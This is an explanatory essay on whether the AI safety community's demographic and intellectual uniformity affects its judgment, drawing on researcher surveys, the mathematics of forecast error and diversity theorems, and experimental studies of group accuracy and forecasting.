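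The organisers of the 2018 survey looked for links between personality and preferred causes. They took each person's average priority for AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other existential risks, and subtracted their average for global poverty and mental health, so a positive score meant the person favoured causes usually associated with the long-term future. People who scored lower on perspective-taking, the habit of imagining how things look to someone else, favoured these causes slightly more, even after the organisers controlled for age and sex. All the links were small, which the organisers thought worth reporting because some people expect personality to have a large influence.

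Another analyst used the same data to compare the personalities of people who called a cause the top priority with those of people who would give it no resources. Comparing five traits across eleven causes took 55 tests. Ten results were significant at the usual threshold, when two or three would be expected by chance. But the analyst had predicted that more open people would favour AI safety, and found no such link. The comparisons also left out everyone between the two extremes. One of the survey's organisers had earlier used the full range of answers and found few links between personality and cause preference.

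AE Studio reports a stronger result for alignment researchers. It trained a random forest to predict their opinions from their scores on personality, values and other traits, and says the predictions were significantly better than chance on various questions about alignment. A random forest is a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees. One tree might first divide people by their liberty scores, then divide each group by conscientiousness, and so on until it reaches a prediction. The company weighted the answers so that the program could not do well by always predicting the most common one.

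One question was whether respondents supported "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". More than 60% did, and the liberty score contributed more than any other trait to a random forest's predictions of who did. This suggests a researcher's general values are related to what they want done about AI. However, a random forest can memorise its training data, so the result is meaningful only if the company measured accuracy on people outside that data.

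A trait can rank as important whether it raises or lowers support for a pause, so the ranking does not show the direction of the link. Most of the researchers in this sample supported pausing or slowing AI development. One reader of the results made the natural guess that people who prize liberty oppose a pause, and thought it helped to explain why much of the alignment community does not back PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt.

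The trait ranked first for a question may still predict the answers poorly, since some trait must rank first even if all of them are weak predictors. For the question about how promising it is to control AI systems, the most important trait was the respondent's own self-control. This could reflect something deep about character, or it could be a coincidence that attracts notice because the word "control" appears in both. Another link that the company calls moderate, between impatience for money and support for theoretical research, had a correlation of 0.19, so impatience accounted for less than 4% of the variation in support (0.19 squared).

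Berg wrote that liberty "generally mediates researchers' willingness to support pausing AI development". Mediation is a causal claim, which a random forest cannot establish. It would mean, for example, that growing up in a libertarian household made people value liberty, which then made them oppose a pause. Researchers might instead adopt their views on both liberty and a pause from the same friends.

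Valuing liberty and opposing a government halt to AI training may also be too similar for the link between them to be very informative. *Understanding Libertarian Morality* introduced a measure of liberty as a moral principle. A later study, *Political orientation, moral foundations, and COVID-19 social distancing*, used nine such questions, six of them about economic freedom and government. One statement was that successful businesspeople have a right to enjoy their wealth as they please. AE Studio's liberty score measures similar attitudes. Someone who generally dislikes government control will probably dislike a government order to stop training AI models, so the link can be explained without a theory of personality.

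Support for a pause is also an opinion about policy, and people who agree on the facts can disagree about policy. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. One favours a halt, while the other thinks that a government strong enough to enforce it would itself be dangerous. They disagree because of their values, and neither has misjudged the risk. The result therefore suggests that recruiting people with different politics could change the remedies the community recommends, but it does not show that values distort the community's estimates of danger.

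Another limitation of the classifier is that it can find only traits that differ among researchers. Liberty had a good chance of ranking first because researchers vary so much on it, while traditionalism had little chance because nearly everyone scored low. If low traditionalism made all of them more worried about AI, the classifier would miss the effect. The same problem weakens the 2018 results on need for cognition, because so many people gave the highest answer. Measuring how shared traits affect the community's beliefs would require a sample that includes people who lack those traits.

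The wording of the question adds to the uncertainty. One reader objected that it combined pausing and slowing development, so people who wanted only to slow it would appear to support a pause. Berg replied that the company wanted to know whether researchers found the present pace acceptable, and that the combined question was good enough for that. Support also varied with experience. The respondent who had answered on behalf of AI Safety Camp found in the data that about 55% of researchers with a published paper supported pausing or slowing, compared with about 75% of those without one.

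### What researchers believed about one another

AE Studio asked respondents whether they agreed with each statement about the field, and later whether they thought the alignment community as a whole agreed with it. The company could then compare what respondents believed with what they thought the community believed.

Respondents misjudged their colleagues' views most on two subjects. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. Most also rejected the idea that researchers should avoid alignment work if it might advance capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, but they expected the community to endorse it. Two respondents complained that the questions on capabilities were unclear, which may account for some of the mismatch.

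Respondents were also more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives than they expected one another to be. More than 55% wanted the field to draw on more disciplines, although they predicted a lukewarm response.

The company compares these results to the false-consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their opinions. The results more closely resemble pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately doubt a view but assume that everyone else holds it. In a meeting of ten researchers, seven might doubt that AGI is five years away, while each of the seven believes that the others expect it. If they all keep quiet to avoid looking foolish, the group will plan for a date that most of them think is wrong.

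To that extent, members saw the field as more uniform than it was. This affects whether errors get corrected, because people who wrongly think they are alone have less reason to speak up. The 2020 critic complained that members value intelligence so highly that dissenters fear looking slow. In both of AE Studio's surveys, respondents overestimated how many colleagues considered high intelligence the most important quality for doing useful work. Effective altruists overestimated it by a factor of about 2.5. The critic may therefore have been wrong about how much members value intelligence but right about the fear, which depends only on what people think others value.

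In written comments, some respondents described the community as small, insular and too influenced by a few leading thinkers, and worried that it had no good way to correct itself. AE Studio used a language model to summarise the comments, so its summary does not show how many people made each complaint. Respondents also praised alignment researchers for their excellent reasoning habits.

Respondents misjudged some of their colleagues' views, but correctly predicted that they would favour interpretability and tests of what AI systems can do, and would be least keen on theoretical work. This may be because researchers can see which projects their colleagues choose, but learn about their private doubts only by asking.

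The survey's format makes the uniformity hard to measure. Each respondent chose a single answer for the community "as a whole", which shows their estimate of the average opinion but not how much disagreement they expected. Someone could have misjudged the average while knowing that the field was divided. AE Studio suggested that a future survey could ask people to predict the full distribution of answers.

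The respondents may also have been right about the community, and the sample unrepresentative. In AE Studio's parallel survey, effective altruists predicted that the movement would rate AI risk among its most promising causes, but the sample preferred global health and animal welfare. The most committed members in the much larger EA Survey did give AI risk very high priority, so the predictions may have described the movement better than the sample did. No comparable survey of alignment researchers exists to show whether the same is true of their views on AGI and capabilities.

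## The mathematics of diversity and group error

A group can be more accurate than its members if their mistakes cancel out. People who think alike tend to make the same mistakes, which do not cancel. Several mathematical results make this idea precise. Advocates of diversity often cite them as proof that varied groups reason better, which is a broader claim than the results support. Applying the results to AI risk would require measurements that nobody has made.

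### When errors cancel

Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, is the best-known advocate of the view that diversity makes groups more capable. Page, in *Making the Difference*, argues that people with varied tools can outperform a group with higher individual ability, both at solving problems and at making predictions. For predictions, the central result is his diversity prediction theorem:

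squared error of the average forecast = average squared error of the forecasts − variance of the forecasts

The variance is the average squared distance between the forecasts and their own average. To derive the theorem, call the true value T, the average forecast A and one person's forecast F. That person's error, F − T, equals (F − A) + (A − T). Squaring both sides gives:

(F − T)² = (F − A)² + 2(F − A)(A − T) + (A − T)²

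Averaging this over everyone in the group eliminates the middle term, because the forecasts' differences from their average add up to zero. The average squared error therefore equals the variance plus the squared error of the average, and rearranging gives the theorem.

The table works through four groups, with a true value of 10 in each case.

| Forecasts | Average forecast | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
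|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 8, 16 | 10 | 18.67 | 18.67 | 0 |
| 14, 15, 16 | 15 | 25.67 | 0.67 | 25 |
| 14, 15, 16, 30 | 18.75 | 119.25 | 42.69 | 76.56 |
| 14, 15, 16, 2 | 11.75 | 35.25 | 32.19 | 3.06 |

Individually, the people who forecast 6, 8 and 16 are only somewhat more accurate than those who forecast 14, 15 and 16. But their errors fall on both sides of the true value of 10, so their average is exactly right, while the other group's average is off by 5.

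The theorem is an identity, so it holds for any set of numbers. It does not imply that adding someone different will reduce a group's error, because a newcomer changes the average squared error as well as the variance. If a person who forecasts 30 joins the group of 14, 15 and 16, the variance rises sharply and the squared error of the average triples. A person who forecasts 2 is also less accurate than any of the original three, but errs in the opposite direction. Adding this person cuts the group's squared error from 25 to about 3. A group that does not know the true value cannot tell whether a newcomer has raised or lowered its error.

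Romaniega (2023) argues in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that ability and diversity play unequal roles in Page's theorem. If every forecaster is exactly right, the group is right without any diversity, but no amount of variance in the forecasts guarantees an accurate average. The variance also can't exceed the average squared error, so forecasts vary widely only when at least some forecasters are badly wrong.

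Calculating the variance requires only the forecasts, but the theorem's other two terms also require the true value. LessWrong users' estimates of the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 vary a great deal, but that is no reason to trust their average. Even the outcome wouldn't show how good the estimates were, because judging probabilities fairly takes many events. The true value is 1 if a catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't, so if there is none by 2100, the lowest forecasts will look best, even if the danger was real and humanity was lucky.

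### A hundred people worth two

Whether errors cancel depends on how strongly they are correlated. Suppose that n forecasters are equally accurate and that, over many questions, their errors average out to zero. Each person's errors have a variance of σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake. The variance of the sum of their errors is n times σ², plus ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ways of pairing one person with another. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

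σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As the group grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero, but ρ stays where it is. For 100 people whose errors correlate at 0.5, the variance is 0.505σ². Two people with unrelated errors would achieve 0.5σ², so the hundred are worth slightly less than two independent forecasters. The same calculation gives the number of independent forecasters to which other groups are equivalent:

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | Limit for a very large group |
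|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A community with highly correlated errors could therefore learn a lot from one outsider. Suppose the outsider is as accurate as each of the hundred members but makes unrelated mistakes. Including the outsider in a simple average of all 101 forecasts barely changes the variance. But if the community gives the outsider's forecast a third of the weight, the variance falls from 0.505σ² to about 0.336σ², as if the group had gained a third independent forecaster. The benefit is much smaller if the outsider knows little about the subject. If the outsider's error variance is ten times a member's, even the best choice of weight only reduces the group's variance to about 0.48σ². Critics who want the community to listen to outsiders and members who think outsiders are ill informed could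 accept the same formula but disagree about which numbers to put into it.

The amount of disagreement within a group does not show how correlated its members' errors are. If 100 people's estimates of some risk have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, their errors might be unrelated and about 5 points each, in which case their average is typically off by only half a point. Or their errors might be about 16 points each with a correlation of 0.9, in which case their average is typically off by about 15 points. The disagreement is the same in both cases because the large shared part of the error moves everyone's estimate together.

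To measure ρ, a researcher would need forecasts from the same people on many questions with known answers, to compare their errors in pairs. Forecasting tournaments can supply such questions, though mostly about events a few months or years away. People might make unrelated mistakes about next year's AI benchmarks and still share a mistaken assumption about extinction.

### Errors that no number of people removes

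The formula assumes that each person's errors average out to zero over many questions. If everyone instead tends to be wrong in the same direction by an amount b, the expected squared error of the group's average becomes:

b² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose that 100 people overestimate risks by 10 points on average, and that the rest of their error has a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.5 between any two people. The expected squared error of their average estimate is 100 + 50.5 = 150.5. Adding a million more people with the same habits would reduce it only to about 150. Making the remaining errors completely independent would reduce it to 101 but leave the 10-point bias. To remove the bias, the group would need members who underestimate risks, or a reason to adjust everyone's estimates downwards.

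Shared bias is different from correlated error. People with correlated errors may all guess too high on one question and all guess too low on the next, so their mistakes even out over a long series of questions, whereas people with a shared bias keep erring in the same direction. On a single question, such as whether advanced AI will cause human extinction, the two would look the same.

Recruiting people of a different sex, age or political outlook reduces a group's error more than recruiting people similar to its current members only if it lowers σ², ρ or the size of b.

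### A random team against a team of the best

Forecasters can average their answers, but researchers can also build on one another's work. Hong and Page (2004) used a computer model to study this kind of cooperation in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In the model, the problem was to find high values among 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100.

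In the main version, each simulated problem solver, or agent, is an ordered list of three different numbers from 1 to 12, which allows 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 agents. An agent with the list (1, 4, 11) checks the point one step clockwise and moves there if its value is higher. It then checks four steps ahead of its current point, then eleven, then one again, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value. Its score is the average value it reaches from all 2,000 starting points. In a team, when one agent gets stuck, the next continues from the same point, and the search ends when no agent can find a higher value.

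Hong and Page compared teams of the ten highest-scoring agents with teams of ten agents picked at random. Over 50 trials, the random teams reached an average value of 94.53 and the teams of top agents 92.56. The top agents tended to have similar lists, so they got stuck in the same places, while a random team usually included an agent that could move on. Picking at random also sacrificed very little ability, since in one run the best agent scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. In a field where the least able people know almost nothing, it would sacrifice far more.

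Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the result, with four main assumptions:

- No agent ever swaps a solution for a worse one.
- No agent finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Whenever a solution falls short of the best, some agent can improve it.
- One agent has a higher average score than every other.

Under these conditions, a large enough team drawn at random will almost certainly outperform an equally large team of the best agents from a still larger pool.

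A small example from Romaniega shows how a weaker agent can help a group do better than copies of its best agent. Four possible solutions are worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. The best agent can move from the first solution to the second and from the third to the fourth. A weaker agent can move only from the second to the third. Starting from the first solution, ten copies of the best agent would get stuck at the second. A group with one of each agent would reach the fourth, because the weaker agent can move it from the second to the third and the best agent can then move it to the fourth.

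The example includes another weak agent, which can move only from the first solution to the second. Over the four starting points, the two weak agents together reach an average value of 13/16, compared with 12/16 for the best agent alone. Romaniega is therefore mistaken in writing that a team without the best agent cannot outperform it in this case.

### Thompson's objection and the replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She noted that the theorem was false as stated because it overlooked ties. If two solutions are equally good, one agent may move the team from the first to the second and another may move it back, so the team keeps moving without making progress. Assuming that no two solutions have the same value repairs the proof.

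Thompson's more serious complaint was that the repaired theorem is trivial. It assumes that no individual agent can always solve the problem, and its other assumptions guarantee that all the agents together can, so together they must do better than any one of them. The comparison with a team of the best agents depends on making copies. Thompson illustrated this with six agents, one for each face of a die. Rolling the die 50 times almost certainly produces a team that includes all six. Rolling it 10,000 times and picking the best 50 almost certainly produces 50 copies of the single best agent, which the theorem assumes achieve no more than one. Copies of an algorithm repeat the same work, but people can divide it up, as ten painters would when painting a house. Romaniega develops this point and offers a rival theorem, without copies, in which ability beats diversity.

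Thompson also argued that the simulation showed the value of randomness, which computer scientists already knew could improve a search. She reproduced Hong and Page's result, then built teams that were as diverse as possible by their measure. These teams did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, replied that her mathematical criticisms were "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, and that she failed to appreciate how social scientists use mathematics, though he saw value in her discussion of randomness. Kuehn has a point, because a simple theorem can be useful if it identifies the conditions under which something happens. But Page had written that the claim was true in the way that 1 + 1 = 2 is true, and had applied it to hiring, where that certainty holds only if real employees meet the theorem's assumptions.

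*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) answers the point about randomness in more detail. Grim and colleagues ran the simulation on 1,000 new sets of random values, with teams of nine, and the random team won 97.6% of the time. They point out that Hong and Page's measure of diversity compares two lists position by position, so (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different although they contain the same three steps. A team could therefore get the maximum score while using only a few different steps. When Grim and colleagues instead chose teams to cover as many different steps as possible, these teams did significantly better than random ones. They also cite another 2019 paper, in which Singer argues that diverse groups clearly beat random ones on some measures of diversity. Their results suggest that Thompson was wrong to credit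 randomness, although she was right that the original measure did not explain the random teams' success.

But Grim and colleagues also found that the "best" agents in the original model were mostly lucky. Because the values around the circle were random, an agent that did well on one circle was no more likely than any other to do well on the next. Real experts can apply their skill to new problems of the same kind. To model this, Grim and colleagues gave random values to only some of the points and filled in the rest along straight lines between them, so that neighbouring points had similar values. Agents that did well on one of these circles tended to do well on others.

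Teams of the best agents narrowly outscored random teams once the average gap between the randomly chosen values exceeded about four points. With a gap of six, they scored 0.760 on average and the random teams 0.756. The random teams regained the lead when agents could draw on a wider range of steps, roughly three times the gap or more. They also did better when everyone searched at once and then moved to the best point anyone had found. Teams that mixed top performers with random agents often did better than either kind alone.

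*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicates and analyses the models, is more sceptical. It finds that although diversity may sometimes beat ability, the models give no reliable evidence of when it does. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, agrees that the theorem does not literally apply to realistic cases. But he argues that "baton-passing", his term for one person picking up a problem where another got stuck, operates in more situations than the theorem covers.

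Baton-passing requires a group to recognise an improvement. Hong and Page's agents all see the same value at each point, so they never disagree about whether a move was good. If an economist tells a group of alignment researchers that the chance of catastrophe is 2% rather than 20%, the group has no such value to show whether it should move. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* raises a similar objection to models of diversity in science, which assume that scientists with the same evidence will agree on how good each approach is. Research on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a catastrophe will happen, is also less developed. Duijf notes in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* that nobody had systematically studied the trade-off between diversity and expertise in small groups that discuss such questions.

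Hong and Page's model fits some alignment research better than it fits estimates of risk. If researchers are building a filter to block requests for weapon designs, a newcomer with an unusual background can propose a change, and everyone can test whether the filter then blocks more of these requests. Nobody can test an estimate of the chance of extinction in the same way.

### When too much communication ends exploration

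Hong and Page's agents benefit from passing on every improvement immediately. In 2007, the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a different model to argue that a group can share its results too freely. His simulated scientists repeatedly choose between two methods, as doctors might choose between two drugs. The doctors all know how well the old drug works, but they begin with different opinions about the new one, which is slightly better. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better, observes how many patients recover, and updates their opinion using these results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.

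Suppose that an old drug cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 55%, and that only doctors who prescribe the new drug produce evidence about it. A doctor who gives the new drug to ten patients has about a 26% chance of seeing four or fewer recover. If every doctor hears about early results like these, they may all return to the old drug. Nobody then tests the new one again, so nobody discovers the mistake. If each doctor hears from only two neighbours, the poor results spread slowly, and some doctors keep prescribing the new drug for long enough to find out that it works better. In Zollman's simulations, sparsely connected groups took longer to agree but were more likely to settle on the better method.

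In a 2010 paper, Zollman found that stubbornness can have a similar benefit, because doctors with strong initial opinions keep testing a drug after others would have given up. But a group with both stubborn members and sparse connections can stay divided long after the evidence should have settled the question. Other researchers later found that the advantage of sparse connections depends on the model's settings, such as how hard it is to tell the two methods apart.

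Wu (2024) found a related effect in *Better than best*, which simulated groups working on a complex problem. Groups whose members always adopted the best solution they knew of could do worse than groups whose members picked at random among the solutions better than their own. If everyone copies the best current solution, the group stops exploring alternatives that might eventually have led to a better one.

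The part of the AI safety community that works in a few Bay Area buildings resembles Zollman's densely connected groups. His model would apply to it if researchers abandoned promising approaches because of a few discouraging early results that everyone had heard about. To find out, someone would have to record which approaches the community dropped and why, then fund a few of them again and see whether they succeed. The model applies less well to estimates of AI risk. Doctors learn nothing more about a drug once they all stop prescribing it, but AI companies will keep releasing new systems that provide evidence about risk, whether or not the community believes the systems are dangerous.

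## Experiments on whether diverse groups judge better

Mathematical models can show how diversity might help a group, but finding out whether it usually does requires studying real groups. Researchers have compared more and less diverse teams hundreds of times. On average, the more diverse teams perform slightly better, but the difference is too small for their members to notice, and results vary widely between settings.

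### Team diversity and performance

Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in the meta-analysis *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, pooled 2,638 correlations from 615 earlier reports, after searching in 13 languages. They registered their main hypotheses and methods in advance, which made it harder to choose an analysis because they liked its result.

| Kind of diversity | Traits studied most often | Average correlation with performance | Chance that the more diverse of two teams does better |
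|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | sex, age | 0.014 | 50.4% |
| Cognitive | level of education, type of degree | 0.020 | 50.6% |
| Job-related | length of service, role in the organisation | 0.042 | 51.3% |

The last column converts each correlation into the chance that the more diverse of two randomly picked teams performs better, assuming that diversity and performance both follow bell curves. For demographic diversity, that chance is about 50.4%.

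Results vary widely around these averages. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of the underlying correlations lie between about −0.17 and 0.22, so diversity goes with noticeably better results in some settings and worse results in others. One likely reason is that members of a diverse team know more between them but may also split into factions. In a separate meta-analysis of 38,304 teams, Traylor, Dinh and colleagues found that demographic diversity went with more social categorisation, the habit of sorting colleagues into "us" and "them".

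Research and development teams, the most relevant to alignment research, had an average correlation of 0.058, compared with 0.020 for other teams, and the figures for creative work were similar. Job-related diversity accounted for much of this difference. Demographic diversity was no more useful in creative or complex work than elsewhere, which counts against the idea that recruiting more women or older people would by itself make alignment research much better.

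But the meta-analysis is only indirect evidence about judgment, because nearly half the studies concerned management teams, and performance often meant something like a company's profits. "Cognitive diversity" also had a narrower meaning than it does in arguments about AI risk. It covered education, personality, values and intelligence, but not assumptions about minds or machines, so a physicist and a lawyer would count as cognitively diverse even if they had learned everything they knew about AI from the same website.

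The average correlation could also be close to zero if performance suffers only when a team is extremely uniform or extremely mixed. Only 33 of the 534 English-language reports tested for such a curve, and only one of these properly checked that performance rose and then fell. This gap matters for the AI safety community, which has so few religious members that it may be near the uniform extreme.

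Most of the studies also compared existing teams, so successful organisations may have attracted more varied staff. Wallrich and colleagues cite an exception, a field experiment in which student teams started real companies. Teams with a wider mix of cognitive abilities did better, whatever their average ability. However, clearly negative results for demographic diversity appeared in print only about a third as often as expected, so even the tiny positive average may be too high.

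### Politically mixed teams on Wikipedia

Political differences might affect judgment more directly than differences in age or sex, at least on political subjects. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, using about 233,000 Wikipedia articles about politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing how much text the editor had added to articles about American liberalism and American conservatism. An article's editors counted as a polarised team if their scores varied widely. A computer program graded the articles on Wikipedia's six-level quality scale.

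Polarised teams produced better articles in all three subject areas, even after the researchers controlled for article length, number of edits, and the number and experience of editors. A one-unit increase in the variance of the scores multiplied the odds of a higher grade by almost 19 for political articles and roughly doubled them for articles on social issues and science.

The figure of 19 is for a one-unit increase, the largest the scale allows, from a team whose members all have the same score to a team divided equally between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. An increase of 0.04 would raise the odds of a higher grade by about 12% for political articles and by 2% or 3% for the others.

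The measurements were rough. Editors' scores had a correlation of 0.35 with the party they said they supported, based on the 28 editors who gave usable answers. The program assigned exactly the right grade 63% of the time. Random errors like these would usually hide a link rather than create one. A more serious problem is that editors choose what to work on, so people who tolerate opponents may also be better editors. A high grade also doesn't guarantee that an article is accurate.

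Mixed teams may have done better because of how they argued on the discussion pages. They argued more, about a narrower range of topics, and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules. According to the University of Chicago's *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds*, their arguments were also less toxic than those in uniform teams. In uniform teams, a lone editor's attempts to correct a perceived bias provoked bitter disputes. If the same happens in AI safety organisations, hiring one conservative may cause similar disputes without improving the work.

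Wikipedia also has only one article on each topic, which forces opponents to deal with one another. AI safety's critics in AI ethics, however, can publish separately, and the co-authorship data suggest that they mostly do.

### Politically uniform groups that grew more accurate

People who share a political outlook can still correct one another's mistakes. In *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) ran two online experiments with 2,240 participants (according to the news site Inverse). They put people in all-Democrat or all-Republican groups and asked factual questions that tend to divide the parties, such as how much unemployment had changed under Barack Obama. Participants answered, saw the average answer of others in their party, and then had two chances to revise.

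George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019) reports that individual answers became 35% more accurate. The two parties' answers also moved closer together, although neither group had seen the other's. Using the same data, Chuang, Suresh and colleagues (2023) found in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* that the error of each group's average fell by about 33% of the true value. If the right answer was 100, the typical group's average ended up about 33 closer to it.

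The average improved because people whose first answers were more accurate tended to revise them less. Suppose the true value is 10 and three people guess 12, 20 and 22, for an average of 18. After learning only what the others guessed, the first person stays at 12 and the other two move halfway to the average, to 19 and 20. The new average is 17, which is closer to the truth.

Reviewers doubted that the experiment captured the atmosphere of real politics. *Empirica*, a description of software for online experiments, reports that the researchers responded by repeating it with a redesigned interface. Becker also pointed out that the participants wanted to be accurate, which may not be true of people arguing in public. The experiment compared uniform groups that exchanged answers with people who revised their answers alone. It included no mixed groups, so it can't show that uniform groups become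 as accurate as mixed ones.

For the AI safety community, the result means that debate can still correct mistakes even though members are alike. It is less clear that they would make good use of outsiders. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, found that people thought others who shared their politics were better at tasks unrelated to politics, and turned to them for help even when someone else was more accurate. A mostly left-leaning or libertarian community might therefore discount a conservative's forecast about AI without good reason.

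### Political uniformity in social psychology

Social psychology is a closer parallel to the AI safety community because it is a research field whose members overwhelmingly share a political leaning. In 2015 José Duarte and five colleagues, including Jonathan Haidt and Philip Tetlock, argued that the near-absence of conservatives was damaging the field's work. They said that liberal values had influenced its questions and methods, and that researchers avoided some topics because they disliked the possible answers.

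One of their examples was a study of people who denied "environmental realities". It counted people as deniers partly for disagreeing that a major ecological catastrophe would come soon unless things changed, but that is a forecast, and doubting it is not the same as denying a fact. A survey of attitudes to AI could make the same mistake by treating doubts about extinction as a failure to understand the technology.

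In another example, many studies had found more prejudice among conservatives, but they had mostly asked about groups that conservatives tend to disagree with. When later researchers also asked about groups on the right, such as evangelical Christians, they found that liberals were prejudiced too. The earlier results were correct for the groups studied, but nobody had thought to ask about groups that liberals tend to disagree with.

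The journal published about thirty replies alongside the article. Many of the commentators agreed that the field had a problem but disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted to improve research methods rather than recruit conservatives. One group offered a checklist to help researchers notice when their values were shaping a hypothesis. Another suggested using a wider range of test materials, which would have exposed the gap in the research on prejudice without changing who did the research.

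Later studies tested the charge directly. In 2018 a team that rated a decade of conference abstracts reported that psychologists described conservatives more negatively than liberals and more often treated conservatism as what needed explaining. The differences were smaller than other psychologists had predicted. In 2020 another team examined 194 studies that researchers had tried to replicate and found that those with liberal-leaning conclusions replicated about as well as those with conservative-leaning ones.

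The replication result eases concerns about careless or dishonest work. But replication can't reveal a biased question, because anyone who repeats the environmental study with the same questionnaire will probably get the same result. In social psychology, political uniformity seems to have affected what researchers asked more than whether their findings would replicate. If AI safety is similar, critics should look for its blind spots in the choice of topics and the wording of surveys before they look for false results.

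### When people see one another's estimates

A crowd's average is useful partly because its members make different mistakes, and they may stop doing so once they know what everyone else thinks. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and three colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students estimated each answer five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some saw no other answers, some saw the average of their group of 12, and some saw all the group's answers.

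The students who saw others' answers became more confident and their own answers moved closer together, but their average did not become reliably more accurate. An observer might have wrongly concluded from their confidence and agreement that the group had learned something. AI safety researchers who read one another's published probabilities of catastrophe before settling on their own could give the same false impression.

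Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, put this finding in a more favourable light. They reanalysed 2,236 trials from six papers, including Lorenz's and the experiments on partisan groups. They began with Page's diversity prediction theorem. Applying it before and after a discussion, and subtracting, gives:

change in average individual error = change in the group's error + change in variance

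When people's estimates converge, the variance falls, so the average individual squared error always improves more, or worsens less, than the squared error of the group's average. For example, if three people estimate 6, 8 and 16 when the true value is 10, their average is exactly right. If they talk and all settle on 12, the squared error of their average rises from 0 to 4, but their average individual squared error falls from 18.67 to 4.

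Estimates converged in 90% of the trials. People who revised their answers were usually more likely to improve than to get worse, often even when their group's average became less accurate. The most skilled people, as measured by their accuracy on other questions, benefited too. So a researcher trying to reach a sensible view of AI risk should probably find out what colleagues think. A government adviser who wants to average those researchers' views would do better to collect them before the researchers talk to each other.

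The exception was groups in which one person had much more influence than the rest. When the average got worse in these groups, individuals showed no systematic gain or loss. Government Executive's *Groups Are Often Smarter Without ‘Opinion Leaders’* (2017) describes an experiment of this kind with more than 1,300 people. In some of its 40-person networks everyone had equal influence, while in others a single leader was connected to everyone. The leaders were more likely to mislead their groups than to improve them, and they kept their influence even on subjects they knew little about.

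In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that whether a dominant member makes a group less accurate also depends on how the group's first estimates are distributed. If the average is already nearly right, almost any leader will pull it away from the truth, but if most people are badly wrong in the same direction, even a leader chosen at random may have a fair chance of being closer to the truth.

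The AI safety community has leaders of this kind, as some alignment researchers complained to AE Studio. Nobody has measured how far these leaders have moved other members' estimates, or in which direction.

### Superforecasters

The best-known group of accurate forecasters is demographically narrow. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament, and Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of political and economic events, such as whether a country would leave the eurozone by a certain date. Each year the project named the top 2% of volunteers superforecasters. Luck alone can't explain their success, because about 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next.

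The project required volunteers to have a university degree. In one analysis of 743 of its regular forecasters, 83% were men and the average age was about 40. They were older than LessWrong users and Astral Codex Ten readers but otherwise similar to them. Defenders of the AI safety community can therefore point out that a mostly male, highly educated group has one of the best forecasting records ever measured.

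This counters the claim that such a group must judge badly, but it isn't evidence that uniformity helps. If 83% of the volunteers were men, about 83% of the top 2% would be men even if sex had nothing to do with skill. The project also didn't recruit a second, more varied pool and give it the same training, so nobody knows whether that pool would have done better.

Research on the tournament credits the forecasters' accuracy partly to ability, since superforecasters scored well on intelligence tests and were unusually willing to consider that they might be wrong. But it also credits several practices that other groups could copy:

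- **Training:** The project randomly assigned some volunteers to a lesson of less than an hour on probability and common biases. It improved their accuracy by between 6% and 11% over the four years.
- **Teams:** Volunteers whom the project assigned to teams, where they could share information and criticise one another's reasoning, were about 23% more accurate in the first year than those who worked alone.
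- **Updating:** The best forecasters revised their probabilities often and in small steps.
- **Scores:** Every forecast received a score once the outcome was known, so people could see which of their habits worked.

A later analysis by Tetlock, Mellers and two colleagues found that training and teamwork helped forecasters mainly by reducing noise, the random scatter in their judgments. Less noise makes each forecaster more reliable but does not remove a bias they all share.

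Many rationalists and effective altruists have adopted some of these practices, such as stating their beliefs as probabilities, and some take part in forecasting contests. These habits are better evidence that they forecast well than their education is. But superforecasters earned their reputation through scores on hundreds of questions, and people who forecast in the same style without such scores have copied only part of the method.

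### From checkable questions to extinction

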